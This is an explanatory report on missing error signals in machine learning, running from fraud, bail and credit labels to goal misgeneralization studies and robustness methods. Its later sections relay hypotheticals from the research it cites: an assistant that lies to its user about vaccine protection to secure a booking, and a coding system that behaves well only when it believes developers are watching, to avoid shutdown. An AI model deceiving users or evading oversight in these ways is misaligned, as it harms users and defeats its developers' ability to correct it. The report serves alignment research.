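# Missing error signals when deployed AI systems pursue misgeneralized values

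## How a wrong classification comes to light

In machine learning, an error signal is any observation from which a developer or a learning algorithm can tell that an output was wrong. Developers need these signals to train a system, to check how well it works after release and to repair it when it fails. A signal may be missing for a mundane reason, such as a customer who never complains. It may also be missing because a capable model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, a failure known as goal misgeneralization, and producing results that look right to everyone who sees them. Researchers have studied the mundane cases for years, and even in those cases feedback works less well than one might expect.

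### A classifier and its labels

A bank may screen card payments for fraud with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier takes in the details of a payment (amount, merchant, time, place) and outputs a probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank blocks the payment if that probability is above some threshold. The payment's label is the correct answer, fraud or genuine, as a person, an instrument or a later event records it. A misclassification is an output that differs from the label the payment has, or would get if somebody checked, so the bank can misclassify a payment without anyone ever recording the right answer.

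Loss is a numerical measure of a model's mistakes. In the simplest version, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the average loss over many payments is the error rate. Training usually uses a smoother loss, such as log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a fraudulent payment, the log loss is about 0.11 if the model gave fraud a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave fraud a probability of 0.1. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average loss over past payments. Computing either kind of loss requires the label.

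The bank trained its classifier on last year's payments and runs it on this year's. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions of training and those of deployment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in P(X), from concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the features. Here X is a payment's features and Y is its label. Feature drift occurs if more customers start to shop abroad. Concept drift occurs if thieves learn to make purchases that look like a typical customer's groceries, because features that used to go with honest payments now often go with fraud.

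The share of frauds can also change, which makes an error rate harder to interpret. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that such a change moves accuracy even when the classifier handles each class as well as before. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of frauds and passes 99% of genuine payments. Its error rate is about 1.2% when frauds make up 1% of payments and about 2% when they make up 5%.

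### From an outcome to a correction

Several things have to happen before a single bad outcome can improve a model. This report divides them into five steps, which together can be called the feedback channel. The division is not standard.

1. The error leaves a trace. A thief's purchase goes through, and a line appears on the cardholder's statement.
2. Someone records the trace. The cardholder notices the line and reports it, and the bank stores the report alongside the payment.
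3. Someone judges the record by the right standard. The bank has to settle whether the payment was fraud or a purchase the customer forgot.
4. Someone traces the error to the model. The classifier may have scored the payment badly, or a clerk may have overridden a good score.
5. Developers use the finding to change the model, by retraining it, moving the threshold or replacing it.

The channel fails if any one step fails, and the later steps are harder than they look. Leest and colleagues illustrate the fourth with a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the recorded activity of many users drops. They may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel and the model may need retraining. Or a join between two database tables may have failed, so that the pipeline filled the missing activity counts with zeros while the users listened as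 much as ever. The model's inputs look the same in both cases. In the second case, the service needs to repair the table, and retraining would build the fault into the model.

The fifth step takes time even when nobody disputes the diagnosis. Banks put a new model through quality checks and manual validation before using it to make decisions. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that this deployment delay adds to the wait for labels, and that six months or more can pass between suspecting a problem and confirming it.

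### How labels arrive in practice

Some labels arrive almost at once, such as the actual electricity demand for a forecast made the day before. A bank may learn whether a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, through a manual investigation, a customer's report, or a chargeback (the reversal of a disputed payment). It takes months to learn whether a loan was bad. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period, and reports that operators of payment systems commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

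The "genuine" labels in fraud data are not fully reliable. Customers rarely tell a bank that a payment was fine, so the bank gives them a reasonable time to react and then assumes that any payment nobody disputed was genuine. This is sensible because most of those payments were. But if a cardholder overlooks a fraud, the bank records its decision as correct, and the next model trains on the fraud as an example of an honest payment.

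Prati and de Faria describe late and missing labels with one expression. Case k arrives at time k, its label takes a further time Δ to arrive, and A is 1 if the label ever arrives and 0 if it never does. An evaluator can use the label at time t only if k + Δ ≤ t and A = 1. Varying whether labels are late and whether some are missing gives four settings, which Prati and de Faria take from an earlier survey: all labels immediately, all labels late, some labels immediately, and some labels late. The last setting, the least explored according to that survey, includes fraud detection and lending.

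If labels arrive equally late for all cases, the harm is limited because the measured error rate is correct, though out of date. Delay does more harm when one class gets its labels sooner than the other, because the labels available at any moment then over-represent that class.

An example with invented numbers shows how errors add up when the only problem with the labels is that they arrive late. A bank makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or 100 a day. Then fraudsters change their tactics, and the error rate rises to 3%, or 300 a day. Every label arrives after exactly 30 days, so the bank makes about 6,000 extra errors before it sees the first label from the new period. The first day's batch makes the change clear, because it contains about 300 errors instead of the usual 100. If retraining and approval take another 30 days, the extra errors come to about 12,000. Better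 statistics would hardly have helped during the first month, because the bank had no labels from the new period to analyze.

The example is optimistic because every decision in it gets a label. Suppose instead that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the bank can identify fraud only by investigating a random 1% of payments, with the same 30-day wait. To estimate what share of frauds the classifier catches, the bank needs at least one verified fraud. According to a formula from Prati and de Faria, it would have to look back over about 600,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding one. Half of these, 30 days' worth, are too recent to have labels. The other half are needed because only about one payment in 100,000 becomes a verified fraud.

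Even that figure holds only if frauds arrive independently, and rare events often come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated bursty arrivals for classes that made up about 8% of cases. If the cases had arrived independently, fewer than 1% of 60-case windows should have contained no member of such a class, but in the simulation 57.6% contained none.

### A simulation of late labels

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) tested how a delay affects an alarm that depends on labels. The data come from a survey of mental health among technology workers, but the monitoring problem is the same as in fraud or credit. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of classifier, predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment. The classifier relied heavily on the respondent's answer about whether mental-health problems interfered with their work.

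Lafrance and colleagues fitted a simulated population to the survey, then weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 equal steps to half its original strength. This simulates people who keep struggling at work but give up on professional help. Their answers about work keep the same distribution, so the drift is almost purely concept drift. Monitors that watched only for changes in the data, without checking predictions against labels, gave no reliable alarm.

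The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.783 at the start to 0.688 at the end. The alarm went off whenever precision, computed from the labels that had arrived, was more than 0.05 below its starting value. Each step covered 500 cases, or about 1.7 days at an assumed 300 cases a day.

| Delay of labels | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
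| None | 0 | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | 18 | None |
| One year | 219 | None |

The last two rows show no alarm because the run was too short. Its 20 steps span only about 33 days, so with a year's delay no detector could have raised an alarm. With a month's delay, the only labels that arrived before the end came from the first couple of steps, when precision had barely moved. Had the run continued, the drop that triggered the alarm at step 6 with instant labels would have triggered one at step 24, around day 40. We can therefore learn little about detectors themselves from this simulation. Delaying the labels delays the alarm by the same amount of time, and whether this is tolerable depends on how fast the world changes and how much harm each error does.

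The alarm was also imperfect with instant labels. It went off at step 6, stopped for three steps, and stayed on from step 10. Some of the drop at step 6 was probably sampling noise. Lafrance and colleagues place the lasting breakdown, with precision consistently below 0.7, at step 14, a weakening of about 35%.

### Selective labels

A late label eventually arrives, but a lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The refusal prevents the outcome that would have supplied the label.

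*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty, using bail as its main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm might help by predicting who would fail to appear in court. But a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released him. The released defendants are the ones judges thought safe, so an algorithm's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on all defendants.

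They get around this with a method they named contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge released 90% of defendants and a stricter one released 80%. Labels exist for the lenient judge's 90%. The algorithm then detains the riskiest of those defendants until only 80% of the original group remains free. Everyone in that remaining group has a label, so researchers can compare the group's rate of failure to appear directly with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. It also leaves out the 10% whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

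*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that Kleinberg and co-authors also worked on the problem in its early years. Bail attracted researchers because judges make millions of bail decisions a year, and each one depends on a prediction. These decisions are also hard to evaluate because a judge may care about outcomes other than the one the algorithm predicts. A decision that looks like an error when judged by failure to appear may be defensible when judged by violent crime. This difficulty arises at the third step of the feedback channel, and more labels of the same kind would not fix it.

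Much of the later work depends on what the decision-maker knew. If a judge used only facts that are also in the file, an analyst can compare released and detained defendants with matching files and estimate the missing outcomes. But a judge also sees things in the courtroom that aren't in the file, and a doctor may order a test for one patient and not another because the first looks sicker. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that analysts who ignore such unrecorded factors will get inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

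The 2026 paper on algorithmic frontiers makes a corresponding distinction. If the decision-maker had information the algorithm lacked, the data may only narrow the algorithm's performance to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the selection of cases for labeling depended only on recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of being labeled. An analyst usually cannot check the first assumption from the data, because the facts that would refute it were not recorded.

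Credit scoring shows how large the error can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that approves applicants with a scoring model, sees repayment only for those it approved, and trains the next model on them. A test on past approved applicants put the default rate among borrowers the model would select at about 1.4%. A test on a representative sample of new applicants put it at about 21%. The size of this gap is specific to the simulated population, so it is not an estimate of the typical gap at banks.

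On real loans the discrepancy was smaller but still costly. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could check estimates against the truth. Tests on approved applicants alone missed the actual default rate by about 3.6 percentage points. Filling in the missing labels with probabilities from an existing score reduced the error to about 1.3 points. Using inferred labels to train a better model brought smaller gains than using them to test one.

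Random approval is the cleanest remedy, since it gives the lender repayment data on applicants its policy would have rejected, but it is expensive because more borrowers default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes how the German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 micro-loans without any scoring, alongside 39,579 that it approved normally. Borrowers in the unscored group defaulted 1.7 times as often as those approved normally.

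Without such an experiment, a lender that approves a bad borrower finds out when the payments stop, but one that refuses a good borrower loses some interest income without knowing it, because nothing in its books shows the mistake. If its model becomes too strict, the default figures improve, and a manager who watches only those figures will conclude that the model is getting better.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same pattern beyond banks and courts, wherever an organisation screens people in or out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the problem arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

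Developers can eventually discover a misclassification if a label exists and somebody collects it. Even in ordinary machine learning, such as screening loan applications, one of those conditions often fails, so classification errors do not always come to light.

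## Why a value error may produce no error signal

A fraud classifier fails by misclassifying payments. A system that pursues a goal can also make a value error, which means that it competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. It may plan well, avoid every obstacle and carry out each step correctly, all in service of the wrong goal. Whether anyone finds out depends on the same five steps that lead from a misclassified payment to a correction, and a value error can interrupt the process at any of them.

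### Goal misgeneralization

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and changes its behavior to collect more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their abilities in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the one their reward was meant to teach.

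Langosco and colleagues define an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions but still behaves as though it were pursuing some goal. A broken agent also earns little reward, so they test for goal-directed behavior by comparing two probabilities for a path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent with some goal would take that path, averaged over the goals it might have. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to its surroundings without any goal, would take it. The behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is larger on average.

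The researchers tested this on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led to the goal's old location, −log p was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, so the agent explanation was far more likely. When the path wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was slightly more likely. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so there they proposed a goal that would explain the behavior and looked for evidence against it.

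*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system. It adds the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition concerns only behavior, so the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

The paper's smallest example shows how correct feedback can fit more than one goal. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, stops most of all. In both training examples, she takes the only non-stop flight available. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices, because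 the penalty for stops determines them, but these weights describe someone who likes expensive night flights.

Suppose the assistant must then choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. The day flight scores −4 and the night flight −11 under Alice's own weights, but they score 4 and 10 under the learned weights. The assistant therefore books the night flight, even though every label it learned from was correct.

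Goal misgeneralization is different from reward misspecification, also called specification gaming, in which the training reward favors unintended behavior and a misbehaving system scores well. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on its training reward once conditions change. Recomputing that reward after release can therefore expose a misgeneralized goal, but it will still give high scores to whatever behavior a misspecified reward taught.

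Loss of ability is usually easier to spot than a value error. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

The cause of an error in a real product can be hard to establish. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The error was easy to see, but tracing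 it to its source, the fourth step of the feedback channel, was difficult.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, which is the only reward, and reaching it ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to a random place within reach. The agents got through the new levels competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

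"Go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward on every training level, so the rewards from 100,000 levels did not favor either goal. The wrong goal produced no error signal during training because it did not lower the reward. On the test levels it lowered the reward immediately, since an agent that runs past the coin finishes without the coin's 10 points.

Even then, someone who saw only the average reward might have mistaken the agents for mediocre coin collectors. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. The agents earned nearly the same average reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not they could see the coin, which suggests that they hit coins by accident on their way to the end.

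A developer also cannot tell from a low score what an agent is pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues thought their agent might be pursuing either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level, so they built levels in which it could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Their training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A developer who had no access to the game's score and watched the critic instead would have seen high estimates just as the agent failed.

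Randomly placing the coin in only 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more often, and more randomization helped further. But the researchers knew that they needed to vary the coin's position. Any training environment holds many features constant, and Shah and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate all the ones that will matter.

### Signals that have no effect or come too late

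The CoinRun agents did not see their scores during the test. Shah and colleagues describe an agent, MEDAL-ADR, that could see its own penalties but did no better. It moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often led the way and sometimes dropped out partway through, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. It received no reward for the act of following.

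Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and kept losing points, ending with a far lower score than it would have gotten by moving at random. The agent received its past reward as an input throughout, so in principle it could have detected the first penalty, stopped following the anti-expert and worked out the correct order itself.

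The first four steps of the channel worked here. The environment recorded each error and judged it by the right standard, and the penalty reached the agent. The fifth step, changing the model, failed. A penalty that arrives as an input changes a trained agent's behavior only if the agent learned in training to react to such inputs, and this agent probably had little practice because its training partner was always right. A penalty can also change the agent's weights, but only while a learning algorithm is running, and none was running during the test. This case is stronger evidence than CoinRun in one respect, because the researchers found the behavior in an existing agent that nobody had built to show it.

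Leaving the learning algorithm on does help, though the correction may come late. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees. It learns as it goes, and nobody resets the grid. When n trees are left, with n below 10, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

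This gives about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.22 with five and 0.09 with one. With no trees, it is one in a million. The best policy is therefore to chop slowly when trees are scarce.

At first the agent is clumsy, and any improvement in its chopping raises its reward, which climbs to a peak. By then it chops even when only one to three trees are left, and most copies of the grid lose all their trees. The agent then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to spare the last few trees. Eventually it chops freely only when seven or more trees are standing.

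Overcutting was slow to affect the reward. While trees were plentiful, the reward kept rising even as the agent's habits became destructive. Once a grid was bare, nothing the agent did earned a reward, so the learning algorithm had almost nothing to learn from. The experiment used 256 copies of the grid, and if all of them were bare, a tree would appear somewhere only once in about 3,900 steps. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the trees never came back, so the error signal was clear but useless.

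### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train large AI models in several stages with different objectives, so a goal from one stage may survive into the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with small agents that learned to reach an object of a given shape and color in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one goal object each, and another 96 went through a second stage with a red or black goal object. Brown and Young then tested each of the 108 agents in mazes containing two objects. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes or colors that no agent had trained on, and counted which object the agent reached first over 100 runs per pair.

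The agents chose fairly consistently between two unfamiliar objects, even though training had not specified what to do with them. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object, similar to a chess player's rating, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting. Shape generally mattered more than color. Features of the first-stage goal also kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them.

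A plausible reason is that the second stage gave no signal against the old goal. In a maze without rings, a remaining tendency to approach rings does not lower the agent's reward, so training on that reward does not correct it. The tendency shows up only when a ring and the new goal appear together.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, using 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. Such a model might warn developers of an unintended goal before it showed up in any outcome. However, the evidence so far comes from a single maze task and network design, with one training run per agent. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages also did almost as well. Fitting the model took a large number of observed choices,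 so developers could use it to extend what they learn from watching agents, but they would still need to watch them.

### Three routes to silence

The researchers could compute the correct reward in all these experiments, but outside a game often nobody can. An error may then go unnoticed because the outcome looks right to whoever checks it, because nobody records the quantity that matters, or because the system's own behavior hides the outcome.

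Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant whose mistakes look right to its user. It learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" fit its training as well as "book what Alice prefers." During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant urges her to go to the restaurant and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus, and she agrees. The booking record would show a meeting that she accepted. The channel fails at its third step, because Alice judges the outcome using false information from the system she is judging. If she falls ill a week later, she is unlikely to blame her scheduler. Professional raters, and AI models that stand in for them, can be misled too.

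Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their medical need. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program.

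Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of unequal access to care, so accurate cost predictions understated their health needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

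A developer who compared the algorithm's cost forecasts with patients' actual bills would have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries similarly evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Doctors reviewed the scores, but this made little difference to the racial makeup of the patients enrolled. Of those who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital's records already contained the diagnoses and laboratory results that exposed the problem, but the usual check on the algorithm didn't include them.

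The developers in this case chose the wrong target. No goal had misgeneralized, because the deployed algorithm did what they had trained it to do. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool, AEquity, can help pick the less biased target from a sample of only 1,024 records. But it can help only if somebody has already measured a better target. A misgeneralized goal could go unnoticed for the same reason, if it differed from the intended goal only in some quantity that nobody compared with the system's results.

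In another hypothetical from Shah and colleagues, an AI system hides the outcome of its conduct. Its developers want it to write the software features they ask for, but it learns the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its changes. For a long time, writing useful code serves both goals. Later, the system understands that its developers monitor it and would shut it down for behaving badly, so it acts on its own goal only when it is confident they will not notice. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

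A system with the intended goal and a system that behaves well only to avoid being shut down would act identically in training, so even a correct reward would score them the same. After release, the channel for error signals would fail at its first step because developers would be looking for problems elsewhere.

### The argument in premises

These cases suggest a general argument about robustness methods, the techniques developers use to keep a model working when conditions change.

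1. A robustness method can find or fix an error only by using some signal that differs between right and wrong behavior.
2. Some value errors make no difference to any signal the method uses.
3. Therefore, the method neither finds nor fixes those errors.

The first premise is hard to deny because a method's verdict or correction depends only on the data it takes in. If a system with the intended goal and one with a wrong goal would produce the same data, the method will give the same result for both, however sophisticated it is. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help if the two systems would still produce identical records. Adding randomly placed coins to CoinRun is consistent with the premise, even though it prevents an error that no one has yet seen in use. It makes the two goals earn different rewards in training, which provides the signal the premise requires.

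The second premise is easier to overstate. It applies only to the information a particular method uses, and another method may use information that reveals the error. A check against blood pressure revealed the health-care algorithm's error, which a check against bills could not reveal. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about AI models. Their account assumes that developers score only a system's outputs, and examining its internal computation might distinguish two systems whose outputs agree. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each method, and it does not show that any value error is undetectable in principle.

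A value error can produce an error signal if someone measures the right reward. In CoinRun, running the game's original reward function on the new levels reveals the error at once. The definition of goal misgeneralization used by Langosco and colleagues even requires low reward in the new conditions, which nobody can establish without some way of measuring it.

Some value errors are obvious to any user, even without a reward function. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated a question about the value of 6 before answering.

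A value error tends to produce no error signal when nobody can compute the training reward after release and nobody present can tell a good outcome from a bad one. CoinRun's reward is a simple rule about whether the agent has touched a coin, so it can still be computed after release. If a model learned from human ratings, its reward came from people who will never see most of what it does for its users.

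Misclassifications can also produce no error signal, as when a lender turns away someone who would have repaid. Misclassification and misgeneralization also overlap. Shah and colleagues' examples of misgeneralization include a skin-cancer classifier that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy. Perhaps the important distinction is whether anyone observes an error, whatever its cause.

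| | Somebody observes the error | Nobody observes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment | A lender refuses a good borrower |
| Value error | The game's score shows that the agent missed the coin | A user accepts a booking because of a false claim |

Methods that detect fraud rely on labeled examples, and they would also work on value errors if the labels were equally good. But the cause of an error can affect whether reviewers recognize it and so whether it gets labeled. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and reviewers check a random 1% of its outputs. If they recognize every error they see, they will find about 10. If the system has learned to seek the reviewers' approval, however, training will have removed many of the errors they can recognize, because those reduced its approval, and left the ones they can't, so the same check might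 find none.

CoinRun's agents do not show this pattern, because where they run does not depend on who is watching. The pattern is not unique to value errors, since fraudsters also keep using whatever gets past a bank's classifier. With fraud, however, the selection comes from an outside opponent, and the bank at least knows that opponent exists.

The line between observed and unobserved errors is blurry. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and that AI is most dangerous where they cannot see the problems. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, the software will start to fail silently, and Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval hides problems in the same way. Other problems escape because nobody thinks to ask about them, or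 because the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with leaded gasoline. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies that feedback comes in degrees. A student who keeps passing harder algebra tests, with the teacher out of the room, provides growing though inconclusive evidence of understanding, and a system's behavior can likewise be evidence about its goals. The essay roughly estimates only an 11% chance that careful iteration would succeed, but maintains that nobody has shown the effort to be doomed. A commenter objects that people who rely on an indirect measure usually misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, and should mostly ignore it. That advice goes too far, because one indirect measure can reveal the flaws in another. Cost misled an industry as a measure of medical need, and comparing it with the count of chronic conditions, which was also indirect,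 exposed the mistake.

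## Robustness methods that need labels or a known reward

Many standard robustness methods compare a system's outputs with trusted labels or rewards. Some use these only before release, so a lack of feedback afterward does not weaken them, but it does leave developers unaware of the errors these methods missed. Others use the system's recent mistakes to correct it as it runs, and they stop working if nobody reports those mistakes.

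CoinRun is a convenient test case for each method because we know both the goal the agents learned (run right) and the reward that shows this goal is wrong (10 points for the coin).

### Labeled tests on shifted data

The most direct way to measure how a model performs under new conditions is to collect labeled data from those conditions and count its errors. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten such tests from real applications. Every example has an input x, a label y and a domain d, such as the hospital or camera that produced it. A shift is a change in each domain's share of the data between training and testing. For example, the test data may include patients from a hospital that was absent from the training data, or a small group of users in the training data may make up a large share of the test data.

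A tumor detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% on tissue slides from the hospitals it trained on to 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. A classifier for toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but only 56.0% accurate for the demographic group it handled worst.

A drop like this might only mean that the new cases are harder. To check, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of old and new domains where they had enough data, and tested both models on the same new cases. On satellite images, the second model identified land use correctly 48.6% of the time in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the first model. The images were hard for both models, but the shift accounted for a substantial part of the first model's errors.

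*WILDS* cannot show how often distribution shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift lowered it substantially. For example, they left out a dataset for recognizing objects in images taken from cars in different locations, where the shift lowered performance only a little.

*Wild-Time* (2022) extended the approach with seven datasets that change over time. Some of the older tests have become easier. The method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), which starts from a pretrained network, raised average accuracy on the tumor slides from 88.7% to 96.7%, but it barely improved the identification of animals in camera-trap photographs (from 31.3 to 32.7 on a 100-point scale). *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that standard tests of this kind no longer challenge large models, possibly because the pretraining data overlapped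 with the test data.

Newer models still lose accuracy on shifts that the tests do capture. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined nine large models pretrained for tabular data, and all did worse under geographic and socioeconomic shifts. Models pretrained on real data scored higher than those pretrained on synthetic data, but their scores fell about as much under the shifts. *OODBench* (2026) reports significant drops in performance for vision-language models.

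Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment was a labeled test on shifted data. It exposed the wrong goal because the researchers moved the coin and could still compute the score. The agents would have passed a test with new scenery and new enemies if the coin had stayed at the right-hand end. Robot benchmarks can also expose a wrong goal, but only if the test conditions make it lead to different behavior than the intended goal would. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), for example, changes a robot's operating conditions while keeping the task and success criterion fixed.

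A test also requires someone to decide what the right answer is. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was an error if the developers meant "lines" and correct if they meant "yellow things," and the training reward was consistent with both. Testing the agent in more mazes would not show whether it was making errors until someone decided which goal was intended.

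### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and a rare group contributes little to that average. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the data and group B 5%. A model that errs on 2% of A and 50% of B has an overall error rate of 4.4%. Another that errs on 6% of A and 10% of B has an overall error rate of 6.2%. Ordinary training favors the first model, even though it gets half of group B wrong.

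Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, prefers the second. It minimizes the largest average loss over a list of known groups:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum runs over those examples. The label y_i enters through the loss ℓ, and a second label, the group, determines which average the example belongs to.

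*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to neural networks. It found that a large network can reach a low loss on every group in training and still do badly on new examples from the worst group, unless training includes enough regularization to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. In *WILDS*, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group of online comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average.

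Developers need a group label for every training example, but as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes, the model does not need group labels for the cases it handles after release. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that developers also need group labels for the validation data, the examples they use to compare versions of a model. Such labels often do not exist, and adding them by hand is expensive. Current research tries to avoid this expense. *ProME* (2026), for example, constructs groups from training data that lack group labels, but it still needs the correct answers.

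Group DRO would not have changed anything in the original CoinRun training. The natural way to group the levels is by the coin's position, which was the same in all of them. Grouping them by scenery or number of enemies would not have helped either, since running right earned the reward in every level. If the coin had been elsewhere in some levels, and the developers had made those levels a group, the agent's losses there would have dominated training. But to define that group, the developers would have had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

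### Invariant risk minimization

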